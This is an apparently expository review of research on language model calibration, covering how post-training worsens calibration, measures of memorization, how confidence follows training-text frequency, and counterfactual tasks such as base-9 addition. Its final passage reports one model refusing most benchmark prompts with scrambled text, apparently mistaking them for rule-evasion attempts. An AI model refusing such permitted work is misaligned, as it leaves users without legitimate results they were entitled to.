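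Nakkiran and colleagues tested more directly whether the models that can predict their own answers are the calibrated ones. They added a small set of trainable weights, known as a LoRA adapter, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained each adapter to produce the short form of the model's own sampled answers straight from the question, leaving out any reasoning that came before the answer. They did not use the correct answers in this training. On held-out school mathematics questions, the combinations of model and answer style whose adapters best matched the model's own answer distribution were among the better calibrated.

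This supports the proposed condition, but there were only 15 combinations. Only the five with step-by-step reasoning and the smallest model's sentences were hard to predict. For short answers the task is nearly trivial, since the model's ordinary output is already close to what the adapter has to learn. Most of the correlation therefore comes from the contrast between reasoning and immediate answers, which might also affect calibration in other ways.

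### What post-training changes

The argument applies only to training with a proper loss such as log loss. Reinforcement learning maximizes a reward instead, which creates different incentives. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right, another has a 40% chance, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time earns $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ on average. A model that always gives the first answer earns 0.6 on average. The reward therefore favours a model that puts 100% probability on an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

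OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which predates this explanation, plots calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but calibration was clearly worse after post-training. A loss of ability is unlikely to be the cause, since the two versions did about equally well on the multiple-choice parts of professional and academic exams.

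Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on MMLU with six newer models and separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, which marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Average ECE, computed from token probabilities, was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the template and 0.220 with it. Post-training therefore caused most of the increase, but the increase varied widely between models. From the base model to the post-trained model with the template, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. *SupportCal* (2026) reports a broadly similar pattern for medical questions.

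If calibration depends on the type of loss, post-training that keeps log loss should harm calibration less than post-training that uses a different loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral 7B, a version of it fine-tuned on example conversations with log loss, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

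*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less clear-cut result for Olmo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training. Every stage worsened calibration on trivia, including the first, which uses log loss. The paper measured confidence as the average token probability of an answer, without combining different wordings of it, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. They can also be reconciled, because log loss favours calibration on the text that the model is training on, and example conversations with an assistant are not trivia questions.

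### Reasoning before answering

Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, makes base models poorly calibrated even without post-training. On the harder mathematics questions, the calibration error of the Qwen3 14B base model was at most 0.03 when it answered at once and 0.20 when it reasoned first, so the subject itself did not cause the poor calibration.

Base models that reasoned were unexpectedly underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right number and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The model's confidence in its most common answer is only 0.6, but that answer is right. If most problems go this way, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is well below it. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school mathematics too, but overconfident on the harder set.

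Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with the self-prediction condition. The model's final answer depends on calculations it hasn't written yet, so at the start it can't estimate the answer well or adjust its first tokens accordingly. Reasoning improves accuracy for the same reason, since it lets the model reach answers it could not have produced immediately.

Base models fail in a related way when they generate long passages of ordinary text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared a model's entropy per token on text it generates with its log loss on human text. The two should be equal in a calibrated model. In base models the entropy rose steadily as the generated text grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Larger models were hardly better with prose. At the rate Cao and colleagues estimated, reducing the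 error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. During training a model always continues human text, but during generation it continues its own, including any odd token that leads to further errors. Cao and colleagues prove that the error can be corrected without raising the loss, but the correction requires predicting the entropy of all the text still to come, which is much harder than predicting whether an answer will mean Sydney.

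### The test set as part of the training text

The proof guarantees calibration only on the distribution on which the model has minimized its loss, and no developer pretrains a model on trivia questions alone. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore assume that each test set resembles a reasonably large part of the pretraining text, and that no easy correction would lower the loss on that part.

A model can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated on each subject. Suppose it has 70% confidence on equal numbers of history and law questions, and gets 80% of the history questions and 60% of the law questions right. It is calibrated over the two subjects combined, and applying the same correction to both would not lower its loss. Raising its confidence on history and lowering it on law would, but the model can do this only if it can tell the subjects apart. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that their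 four test sets are easy to tell apart. The five examples in each prompt must help.

A saving of 0.023 nats on one-millionth of the training text lowers the average loss by about 0.00000002 nats, and nobody has shown that training reliably finds savings that small. The assumption is more plausible for popular benchmarks. OpenAI, for instance, deliberately included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the assumption to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that matches the frequencies of the text will be confident and wrong where people often repeat a false belief.

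The argument doesn't guarantee calibration on questions unlike those in the pretraining text. If the text contains no questions of a certain kind, the loss doesn't depend on the model's confidence in answering them. A model could answer them with 90% confidence and be right half the time, and training would never have penalized it. A correction learned on familiar questions may carry over, since the model uses the same parameters for both, but this doesn't follow from the proof.

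Calibration may be poor even on some fairly ordinary questions. Tan and colleagues used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to score answers written by its post-trained version. The ECE was 0.03 on TriviaQA, but 0.25 on Natural Questions (real search queries) and 0.30 on SQuAD (questions based on Wikipedia passages). This is only indirect evidence against the assumption, because the base model did not write the answers and the score did not group them by meaning.

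The argument also doesn't depend on how a model arrives at its probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues note that it applies to decision trees, which sort cases into bins and store one probability for each, so training can correct any bin by changing its stored number. A table of word counts works in much the same way, and it can predict its own answers perfectly because they are already in the table. A network with a general uncertainty signal could satisfy the same conditions in a quite different way, and the loss would not distinguish between the two.

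The experiments rule out only memorization of the specific questions. Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and SimpleQA from 2024, so the model cannot have seen the questions in training. The adapters also predicted the models' answers to questions the adapters were not trained on. However, most of the facts SimpleQA asks about were on the web long before 2024, and a model's confidence in such a fact could still depend on how often the training text repeated it.

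## How far probability and confidence follow the frequency of facts in training text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the definition of memorization into a measure by comparing models that trained on a document with models that did not. The counterfactual memorization of a training document $x$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\bigl[M(A(S), x)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\bigl[M(A(S), x)\bigr]$$

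Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ measures that model's performance on $x$. Zhang and colleagues used as $M$ the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. If models trained on a news report predict 70% of its tokens correctly and models not trained on it predict 45%, the report's score is 0.25.

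The measure takes a lot of compute because a stable score requires averaging over many models. Training is partly random, so two models whose training data differ by one document also differ for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 of the 400 had seen any given document and about 300 had not, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document. Repeating this with models of many billions of parameters would take a prohibitive amount of compute.

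An old news report in capital letters scored 0.65, while an article about stock options that followed a fixed template scored only 0.04, because the other models had been trained on nearly identical articles. Among documents with near-duplicates, the correlation between the number of duplicates and the score was −0.39. Removing one of a thousand documents that state a well-known fact changes almost nothing, so the fact will score low even if the model depends entirely on those documents, and a low score doesn't mean that the model inferred the fact.

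The same 400 models also show how much training on one article improves accuracy on another. For most test articles, no single training article made a noticeable difference. The exceptions were pairs of very similar articles. A report about the former Pope Benedict raised accuracy on an almost identical report by 12 percentage points, and an account of an ice hockey game raised accuracy on a slightly reworded account by 7 points. A single document can thus improve accuracy on similar ones, as similarity-based association requires, but the effect shrinks quickly as the wording diverges.

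Whether frequent strings are memorized before rare ones can depend on how memorization is measured. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B on an artificial language and followed three strings of different frequency. One common measure counts a string as memorized once the model predicts it easily enough. By this measure, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. The order was reversed for counterfactual memorization, which measures how much seeing a string improves the model's prediction of it. A frequent string shares more of its patterns with other strings, so the model learns to predict it fairly well without seeing it, and seeing it adds less.

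### Recalled, likely and guessed text

Studies of privacy and copyright usually call a passage memorized if the model, given its opening, is likely to continue it word for word. This counts too much. "United States of America" is a likely ending for many sentences, and a model that produces it need not have stored any one of them. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs no retraining. An opening $p$ and its continuation $s$ count as memorized only if

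$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the continuation. In the second, $P(s)$ is the average probability of the same continuation after random openings from the training data. The main experiments drew 5,000 openings at a time. If a name has a probability of 0.3 after its own opening and 0.1 after random ones, the ratio is 3, and the name is simply common. If its probability after random openings is 0.0002, the ratio is 1,500, and the model associates the name with this opening in particular. A sentence ending in "Saginaw Bay" had a ratio of 2.9, while the model number of a computer power supply had a ratio of 1,560.

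Tiwari and colleagues checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization on 50 Wikipedia passages, retraining a small model without each passage in turn, and found a correlation of 0.71. They then applied the test to OPT and Llama models. In the largest of these models, 55% to 90% of the sequences that count as memorized under the usual definition failed the test, as did about 40% of a set of passages that each occur only once in the training data. These percentages depend on the threshold $n$, which they set for each model using continuations known to be easy to predict.

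The test can also give a high ratio for text the model needn't have memorized. After a list of numbers from 1 to 618, "619" is very likely, but it is rare after random openings, so the ratio is high even though the model only has to count. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, in *Guess or Recall?*, treat such cases separately. They took passages in which Pythia models, given 32 tokens, reproduce the next 32 exactly, and classed a completion as a guess if it continued a repeating or counting pattern or overlapped heavily with its opening. One example was a block of drawing commands in which only the numbers go up from line to line. A significant proportion of the completions were guesses. A classifier given only the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on earlier ones, could separate guesses from recalled text fairly reliably, so the distinction isn't just a matter of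 definition.

### Output probabilities and counts

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, measured how the size of a probability relates to the number of times a fact appears, which none of the measures above does. They called this relation distributional memorization. They used Pythia models of 13 million to 12 billion parameters, which were trained on the Pile, a public and searchable collection of about 207 billion tokens. They also confirmed that the Pile shared no long word sequences with their test sets, so leaked test items are unlikely to explain the results.

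The method builds a count table for each task. It first pairs phrases in the questions with phrases in the answers that are close in meaning. For each pair, it counts the training documents that contain both phrases and divides by the number that contain the question phrase:

$$P(s_y \mid s_x) = \frac{C(s_x, s_y)}{C(s_x)}$$

If 1,000 documents contain "wrote Hamlet" and 900 of them also contain "Shakespeare", the table gives "Shakespeare" a probability of 0.9. This is the formula for an n-gram model, except that the phrases may be far apart in the document. Wang and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the table's and the language model's probabilities for the same answer phrases. A value of 1 means the phrases are in the same order in both rankings, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

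The correlation was strongest for trivia questions (TriviaQA), where it exceeded 0.35 with three-word phrases from the questions and grew with model size, as did accuracy. For the parts of MMLU that mostly test knowledge, it exceeded 0.25 but shrank as models grew. Translation and school mathematics (GSM8K) showed no significant correlation. Wang and colleagues also tried a table that predicts each token from the longest stretch of preceding text found in the Pile, a method that *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also uses. On TriviaQA, its correlation was below 0.25. The models had apparently absorbed which names and topics occur in the same documents more than the exact wording of sentences.

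Changing the instructions had effects in the same direction. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task's instructions using phrases that were more or less common in the training text. All five models tested answered more trivia questions correctly with the common phrasing. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, accuracy was 36.4% with common phrasing and 29.8% with uncommon phrasing. On school mathematics, accuracy was slightly higher with uncommon phrasing each time, by at most two percentage points.

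The contrast with reasoning is weaker than it looks, because Pythia models get fewer than 5% of the mathematics problems right. The lack of a correlation on problems that a model almost always fails is little evidence of how it would solve them. Wang and colleagues also define generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so even random noise in the model's probabilities would count as generalization. The translation result is more informative. Larger models translated better, and they translated best where the training text had more relevant phrase pairs, but their probabilities did not follow the number of those pairs.

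Even for trivia, a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in rank. The correlation also uses the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, whether or not the model would give that answer. Like AUROC, it depends only on order, so it can't show whether the probabilities are calibrated.

### Popular answers and misplaced confidence

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six post-trained models who directed a film, who performed a song, and where a basketball player was born. They had no access to the training data, so they used two substitutes for frequency. The first, popularity, is the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about a person, place or work. The second, co-occurrence, is the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. They measured confidence as the average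 probability of the tokens in the model's answer.

According to *Popular but Wrong*, models that don't know an answer tend to give one that is more popular than the truth. This is clear for basketball, where 69% to 79% of the five open models' wrong birthplaces were more popular than the right ones. ChatGPT (the 2023 model GPT-3.5 Turbo) kept naming the same places, and only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. The pattern is doubtful for films and songs, where 44% to 64% of the open models' wrong answers were more popular than the truth. One would expect about half if popularity made no difference. ChatGPT's wrong film directors were typically less popular than the right ones, with a median of 5 language editions against 21.

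The evidence on confidence is stronger. Among wrong answers about films, the rank correlation between confidence and co-occurrence ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 across models, after adjustment for the popularity of the film and of the answer, and for songs it ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. The correlation was no weaker in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than in the 7-billion version. For basketball it was close to zero, probably because few articles mention both a player and his birthplace, so the counts hardly vary.

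Ni and colleagues suggest an explanation. Repeated exposure to a name makes the model more likely to produce it. Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to its answer. If the training text rarely links a film to its director, the model may assign a higher probability to a better-known director or the film's producer. It then gives the wrong name, with a confidence that reflects how strongly the text associates that name with the film in any role. Ni and colleagues note that their results are correlations and don't establish this cause.

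Confidence here is the average of the token probabilities, which may also make it higher for famous names. Suppose the first token of a famous two-token name has a probability of 0.4. Given the first name, the surname is almost certain, say 0.98, so the average is 0.69. For an obscure person's name with the same 0.4 on the first token, the surname might have a probability of 0.5, so the average is 0.45. The famous name gets higher confidence even though both first tokens are equally probable.

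Ni and colleagues then used popularity to correct the models' confidence. For each model and question set, they trained a small neural network on half of the answers to turn the original confidence and the popularity counts into a new probability, and tested it on the other half. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050. But another test in the paper shows that popularity contributed little to the drop in ECE.

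| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original token probability | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.839 |
| Corrected without popularity | 0.052 | 0.158 | 0.840 |
| Corrected with co-occurrence | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.877 |

A network that received only the original confidence reduced ECE to 0.052. The models were predictably overconfident, so the network only had to learn how often answers at each confidence level were right. Co-occurrence improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, which rescaling the original confidence could not do. The benefit shrank when Ni and colleagues trained the network on one set of questions and tested it on another. AUROC rose only from 0.828 to 0.845, and ECE was slightly worse with co-occurrence than without it.

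### Where a stated percentage comes from

The confidence a model states after an answer, such as "0.9", might depend on training texts about the subject or on training texts in which people state their confidence. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) try to distinguish these two influences with a method called TracVC. They applied it to 11 versions of OLMo and Llama models, chosen because their training data are at least partly public, using about 4,800 questions from five sets.

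For each question, the model first gives an answer and then a probability that the answer is correct. A keyword search finds the ten training texts most similar to the question and answer, and the ten most similar to the request for a probability and the model's reply. Xia and colleagues then estimate the influence of each text without retraining. They compute the gradient of the loss on the training text, $g_d$, which gives the direction in which training on that text would shift the model's parameters. They do the same for the whole exchange, $g_t$, and measure how closely the two directions agree:

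$$\psi = \frac{g_d \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_d\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert}$$

Comparing each of the ten content texts with each of the ten confidence texts gives 100 comparisons per question. The final score is the number of comparisons in which the content text has more influence, divided by the number in which the confidence text does. A score above 1 means content matters more.

| Model | Score | Comparisons won by content texts | Score without the stated number |
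|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
| OLMo 7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that the 13-billion-parameter model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. For one question, about the genre of *Foxy Brown*, a text about confidence influenced the older OLMo model more than most content texts do. Yet all three models are fairly close to an even split between content and confidence texts, and the claim that larger models rely less on content rests on a single large model. Further post-training raised the score in some models but not in others. The outcome also depends on how the influences are summarized, since content texts had the greater average influence even in the 13-billion-parameter model.

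The last column of the table shows a more serious problem, which is that the scores hardly changed when Xia and colleagues removed the stated probability from the exchange and repeated the calculation. This result, which they take as a sign that the method is robust, also suggests that the scores mostly reflect the question, the answer and the wording of the request, which make up nearly all of the exchange. If so, the method can't show why a model writes 0.9 on one question and 0.6 on another. Gradient comparisons are also only a substitute for the retraining that Zhang and colleagues carried out, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates sometimes predict its effects poorly.

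It remains plausible that a model's stated percentage follows how often phrases like "90% sure" appear in its training text, rather than how often any fact about *Foxy Brown* does. Finding out how much those phrases affect the percentage would require retraining the model without them.

### Frequency as evidence

A model whose confidence follows frequency may be doing the right thing, because models are more often right about common facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked nearly 9,000 of them against publication databases. For 16 models of conventional design and known size, the accuracy of the references followed an S-shaped curve:

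$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of published works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size and topic together explained 60% of the variation. The effect of size fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that limited capacity causes models to invent references. The number of works on a topic is an imperfect measure of repetition, since a larger field also has more real references to recall. A model would be better calibrated if it were more confident about references in heavily studied fields.

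The data in *Popular but Wrong* support the same view. For films and songs, co-occurrence alone distinguished right answers from wrong ones about 87% of the time, compared with about 81% for the model's confidence. For basketball, confidence did better, at 69% compared with 62% for co-occurrence.

Ni and colleagues divided the open models' answers into four groups by confidence. In every group, right answers about films had higher co-occurrence than wrong ones, by 10 to 16 articles on average. The same was true for songs, except among one model's most confident answers, where there was practically no difference. If the models gave frequency too much weight, answers with high counts would instead be wrong more often than other answers with equal confidence. Answers within a group still differ somewhat in confidence, which could explain part of this result, but the higher AUROC after correction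 also suggests that the models' confidence makes too little use of co-occurrence on these questions. The models do give popular wrong answers, but that doesn't show they would be better calibrated if they ignored frequency.

Popularity can also be a sensible basis for a guess. Someone who has never heard of a basketball player should guess that he was born in a large city, because more players come from large cities than from any particular small town. The mistake is to be confident in that guess. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 7% of birthplaces right, but its average confidence was 0.82. Much of this overconfidence may come from post-training, which tends to make token probabilities overconfident, but Ni and colleagues did not test base models.

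Language models are less confident on rarer questions, but their confidence doesn't always fall as much as their accuracy. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, used pairs of questions about a single fact. One question asks for a celebrity's parent, and the other names the parent and asks for the child, which is a much less common way round. ChatGPT's error rate rose from 42% on the first kind to 87% on the second, but the share of answers it labelled "uncertain" rose less, from 23% to 56%.

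The paper concludes that models judge their own knowledge better on rarer questions, because confidence and correctness agreed more often there. With token probabilities and a cut-off chosen for each question set, agreement rose from 77% on the more common questions to 88% on the rarer ones. But a model that marked every answer as uncertain would have scored 87% on the rarer questions, because it got so few of them right.

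Using frequency as evidence can also give a different probability from copying it. Suppose again that seven documents date a bridge to 1932 and three to 1933, that both years are equally likely beforehand, and that each document independently has the right year 80% of the time. Each document for 1932 then multiplies the odds by 4, and each document for 1933 divides them by 4. The odds for 1932 come to $4^{7-3} = 256$ to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If instead the seven documents all copied one source and the three copied another equally reliable one, there are only two independent sources, which disagree, and the probability is 50%. Next-word training favours 70% in both cases, because that best predicts the year in the next such document. As a degree of belief about the bridge, 70% is too low in the first case and too high in the second. These errors may cancel out over many facts, which would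 leave the model calibrated on average.

The stored-association hypothesis predicts copying of this kind, but a correlation with frequency doesn't establish it. A general uncertainty signal could also follow frequency if it responds partly to how familiar the model is with the subject.

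## Familiar tasks under changed rules

On most questions, the most common answer in the training text is also the correct one, so it is hard to tell whether a model's confidence follows frequency or correctness. Counterfactual tasks can separate the two by changing the rules of a familiar task so that the common answer is wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven such tasks to find out how much of a model's accuracy depends on the usual rules.

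They treat a task as a function that turns an input $x$ into an output under a set of conditions $w$, which they call a world model:

$$f_w : X \to Y$$

For addition, $x$ is a pair of numbers and $w$ includes the number base. The default world is the set of conditions behind most examples of the task in ordinary text, which for addition means base 10. A standard test set uses new inputs but keeps the default world. A counterfactual test changes $w$ and describes the new conditions in the prompt. The model's answer is then the output it finds most probable given both descriptions:

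$$h(f,w,x) = \underset{y'}{\arg\max}\; P\bigl(y' \mid \mathrm{prompt}_f(f,x),\, \mathrm{prompt}_w(w)\bigr)$$

If a task is equally hard under the usual and the changed rules, a model with a general procedure should do equally well under both. A drop in accuracy under the changed rules means that some of the model's ability works only under the usual ones. The changed rules may still appear in the training text, but less often than the usual ones.

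Adding 15 + 26 takes the same steps in base 9 as in base 10, except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In base 10, 5 + 6 is eleven, which is one ten and one, so the last digit is 1 and 1 carries over. The next column is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 41. In base 9, eleven is one nine and two, so the last digit is 2 and 1 carries over. The next column is again 4, and the answer is 42.

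A model might also fail because it ignored or misunderstood the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question under the same instruction. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. A model that understands the instruction will answer that 30 follows 28.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and Google's PaLM 2, with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step". With the phrase, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9, although it passed 90% of the checks on whether it understood base 9. Misunderstanding the base therefore can't account for most of GPT-4's errors, but it could account for many of Claude's, since Claude passed only 47.5% of the same checks.

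The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on all eleven tasks, with the step-by-step phrase except for writing programs. Ranges cover several versions of a change.

| Task | Usual condition | Changed condition | Usual (%) | Changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at position 0 | Lists start at position 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
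| Writing programs | Lists start at position 0 | Lists start at position 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Finding subject and verb | English word order | Five other word orders | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 |
| Logical deduction | Premises that fit common sense | Premises that violate it | 98.8 | 82.7 |
| Locating objects | Usual compass directions | Swapped, rotated or random directions | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 |
| Drawing with code | Upright objects | Flipped or rotated objects | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 |
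| Guitar chords | Standard tuning | Five other tunings | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 |
| Notes of a melody | Usual key | Other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 |
| Legality of chess openings | Standard board | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| The card game SET | Usual rule | Opposite rule for one attribute | 100.0 | 61.0 |

Accuracy fell on every task, but by very different amounts. It was closest to chance on chess. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so random guessing would score about 50%, and the observed accuracy of 53.6% is within the margin of error of that.

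### Recitation and procedure

A model that ignored the instruction and recited base-10 sums would still get some base-9 questions right, because about a quarter of random two-digit sums, such as 12 + 13 = 25, are the same in both bases. The test seems to contain few of these sums, since Claude scored 99.8% in base 10 and only 0.2% in base 9 when it answered without steps. So GPT-4 must have done something other than recite base-10 sums to score 38.6% in base 9.

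It might have recited base-9 sums from its training text instead, but its response to worked examples makes this unlikely. Wu and colleagues put up to 16 worked sums in the prompt and also varied the number of digits. These are GPT-4's accuracies, in percent:

| Question | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits, no examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
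| 3 digits, no examples | 56.8 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 24.2 | 33.2 |
| 4 digits, no examples | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| 2 digits, 1 example | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 digits, 16 examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Sixteen examples in the prompt raised accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. They can't contain the answers to a thousand other sums, and they don't change the network's parameters, so the model must have applied a procedure it could already carry out to some extent. The last eight examples added less than three points, which suggests that more examples would not close the remaining gap.

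With two-digit numbers and no examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, so accuracy seems to depend on how often a base appears in the training text, not on how much it resembles base 10. This order didn't always hold. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4 did worse in base 16 than in base 9, and with 16 examples it did equally well in both. A single example lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because both bases need letters for the digits above 9.

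Familiarity also affected accuracy in other tasks. GPT-4 located all three objects in a question correctly 71% of the time when north and south were swapped, but only 23% when east and west were. Some plotting software has a vertical axis that points downwards, so the training text probably contains many examples with north and south swapped. In the logic task, all four models were more accurate when more of the premises were true in the real world, although the truth of the premises does not affect whether a conclusion follows from them.

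Wu and colleagues also read the effect of extra digits as a sign of memorization, since accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. This is weaker evidence than it looks. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for the model to have stored most of the sums. It is more plausible that it has stored the hundred sums of single digits and applies a carrying procedure to them. An unreliable procedure would also produce a faster decline without any memorization. A model that gets each column right 99% of the time gets 98% of two-digit sums and 96% of four-digit sums right. At 62% per column, it gets about 38% and 15%, and GPT-4's figures in base 9 were 38.6% and 14.6%. (In base 10 it fell further than this simple model predicts, to 83.4%.)

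Models that did well on the usual version of a task also tended to do well on the changed version, and chords that were hard for GPT-4 in standard tuning were also hard for it in other tunings. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist in one model. This matters for calibration because a single answer may depend on both. In addition, for example, a model may apply the carrying rule quite generally but rely on column sums it has memorized for one base.

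### Whether the changed tasks are harder

All of this assumes that the changed task is no harder than the original, which Wu and colleagues admit they can't guarantee. Base 11 has one more digit to keep track of, and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. The melody task may have an extra step, since musicians often recall a note in the usual key before transposing it to an unusual one.

They reply that a model could store a melody as a pattern of intervals and apply it directly in any key, so a model that has to recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it depends too much on that key. This is a fair point about how the model stores melodies, but in making it they concede that the lower accuracy could come from the additional step.

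The arithmetic results are better evidence against the objection. Base 8 has fewer digits than base 9, so its sums are slightly longer and carry slightly more often. If intrinsic difficulty were the main cause, GPT-4 should have been slightly less accurate in base 8 than in base 9, but it was 22 points more accurate. Difficulty may still explain some of the 60-point gap between bases 9 and 10, but no one has shown how much.

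Another objection is that the result is trivial, because a model will do best on what it has seen most. Wu and colleagues answer that a learner with an abstract concept of addition could apply it in any base. They suspect people would make mistakes under time pressure but get the sums right with enough time. The worked examples in a sense gave the model more time, and a gap remained.

The tests can also understate how much a model relies on memorization. If a logic puzzle about dogs is changed to be about headphones, a model could turn "headphones" back into "dogs" and solve the familiar puzzle. No such substitution works for arithmetic in base 9. A small drop in performance is therefore weaker evidence of a general procedure when a test only replaces words than when it changes how the task works.

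### Reasoning models

McCoy and colleagues (2023) predicted that next-word training would make models do better when the correct answer is probable text, and better on common tasks than on rare ones. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same was true of o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers.

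One task was to decode a shift cipher, in which each letter moves forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 12 turns "cat" into "omf", and a shift of 13, which is much more common on the internet, turns it into "png". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, yet o1 decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable text and 47% of those with the least probable.

Task rarity had a smaller effect. Earlier models were much better at making acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, but o1 scored 100% and 99.9%, respectively. Because these scores were too close to perfect to reveal much difference, McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more reasoning tokens on second-letter acronyms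 than on first-letter ones, despite almost equal accuracy. A confidence score that fell as reasoning grew longer would therefore be too low for second-letter acronyms.

The effect of answer probability matters more for confidence. A message of improbable text will usually get lower token probabilities than one of ordinary text. Since o1 is also wrong more often on improbable messages, its token probabilities and accuracy may fall together. Token probabilities would then be somewhat useful for ranking answers, but that wouldn't make them calibrated.

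A model trained with reinforcement learning can get excellent results on new questions of a familiar kind and still be unprepared for changed rules. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on a mathematics benchmark's official training questions and another on its test questions. Both copies scored 74.0% on the test, so training on the exact questions gave no advantage. But models trained this way struggled with counterfactual problems.

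By 2026 the strongest models could handle familiar problems presented in very strange ways. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) changed the text of problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, in 13 reversible ways. For instance, they reversed the letters of each word, alternated the words of two different problems, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explained how to recover the original text, and the mathematics stayed the same.

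| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron 7B | 53% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 52% because it refused most of the prompts that scrambled individual characters, so its score is not evidence about its reasoning. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training made it treat scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. The open-weight models, by contrast, failed at the tasks themselves, and Qwen3 got nothing right under some of the changes. Even Gemini dropped from 99% to 65% on the 2024 problems when the text ran up and down columns instead of back and forth along rows.

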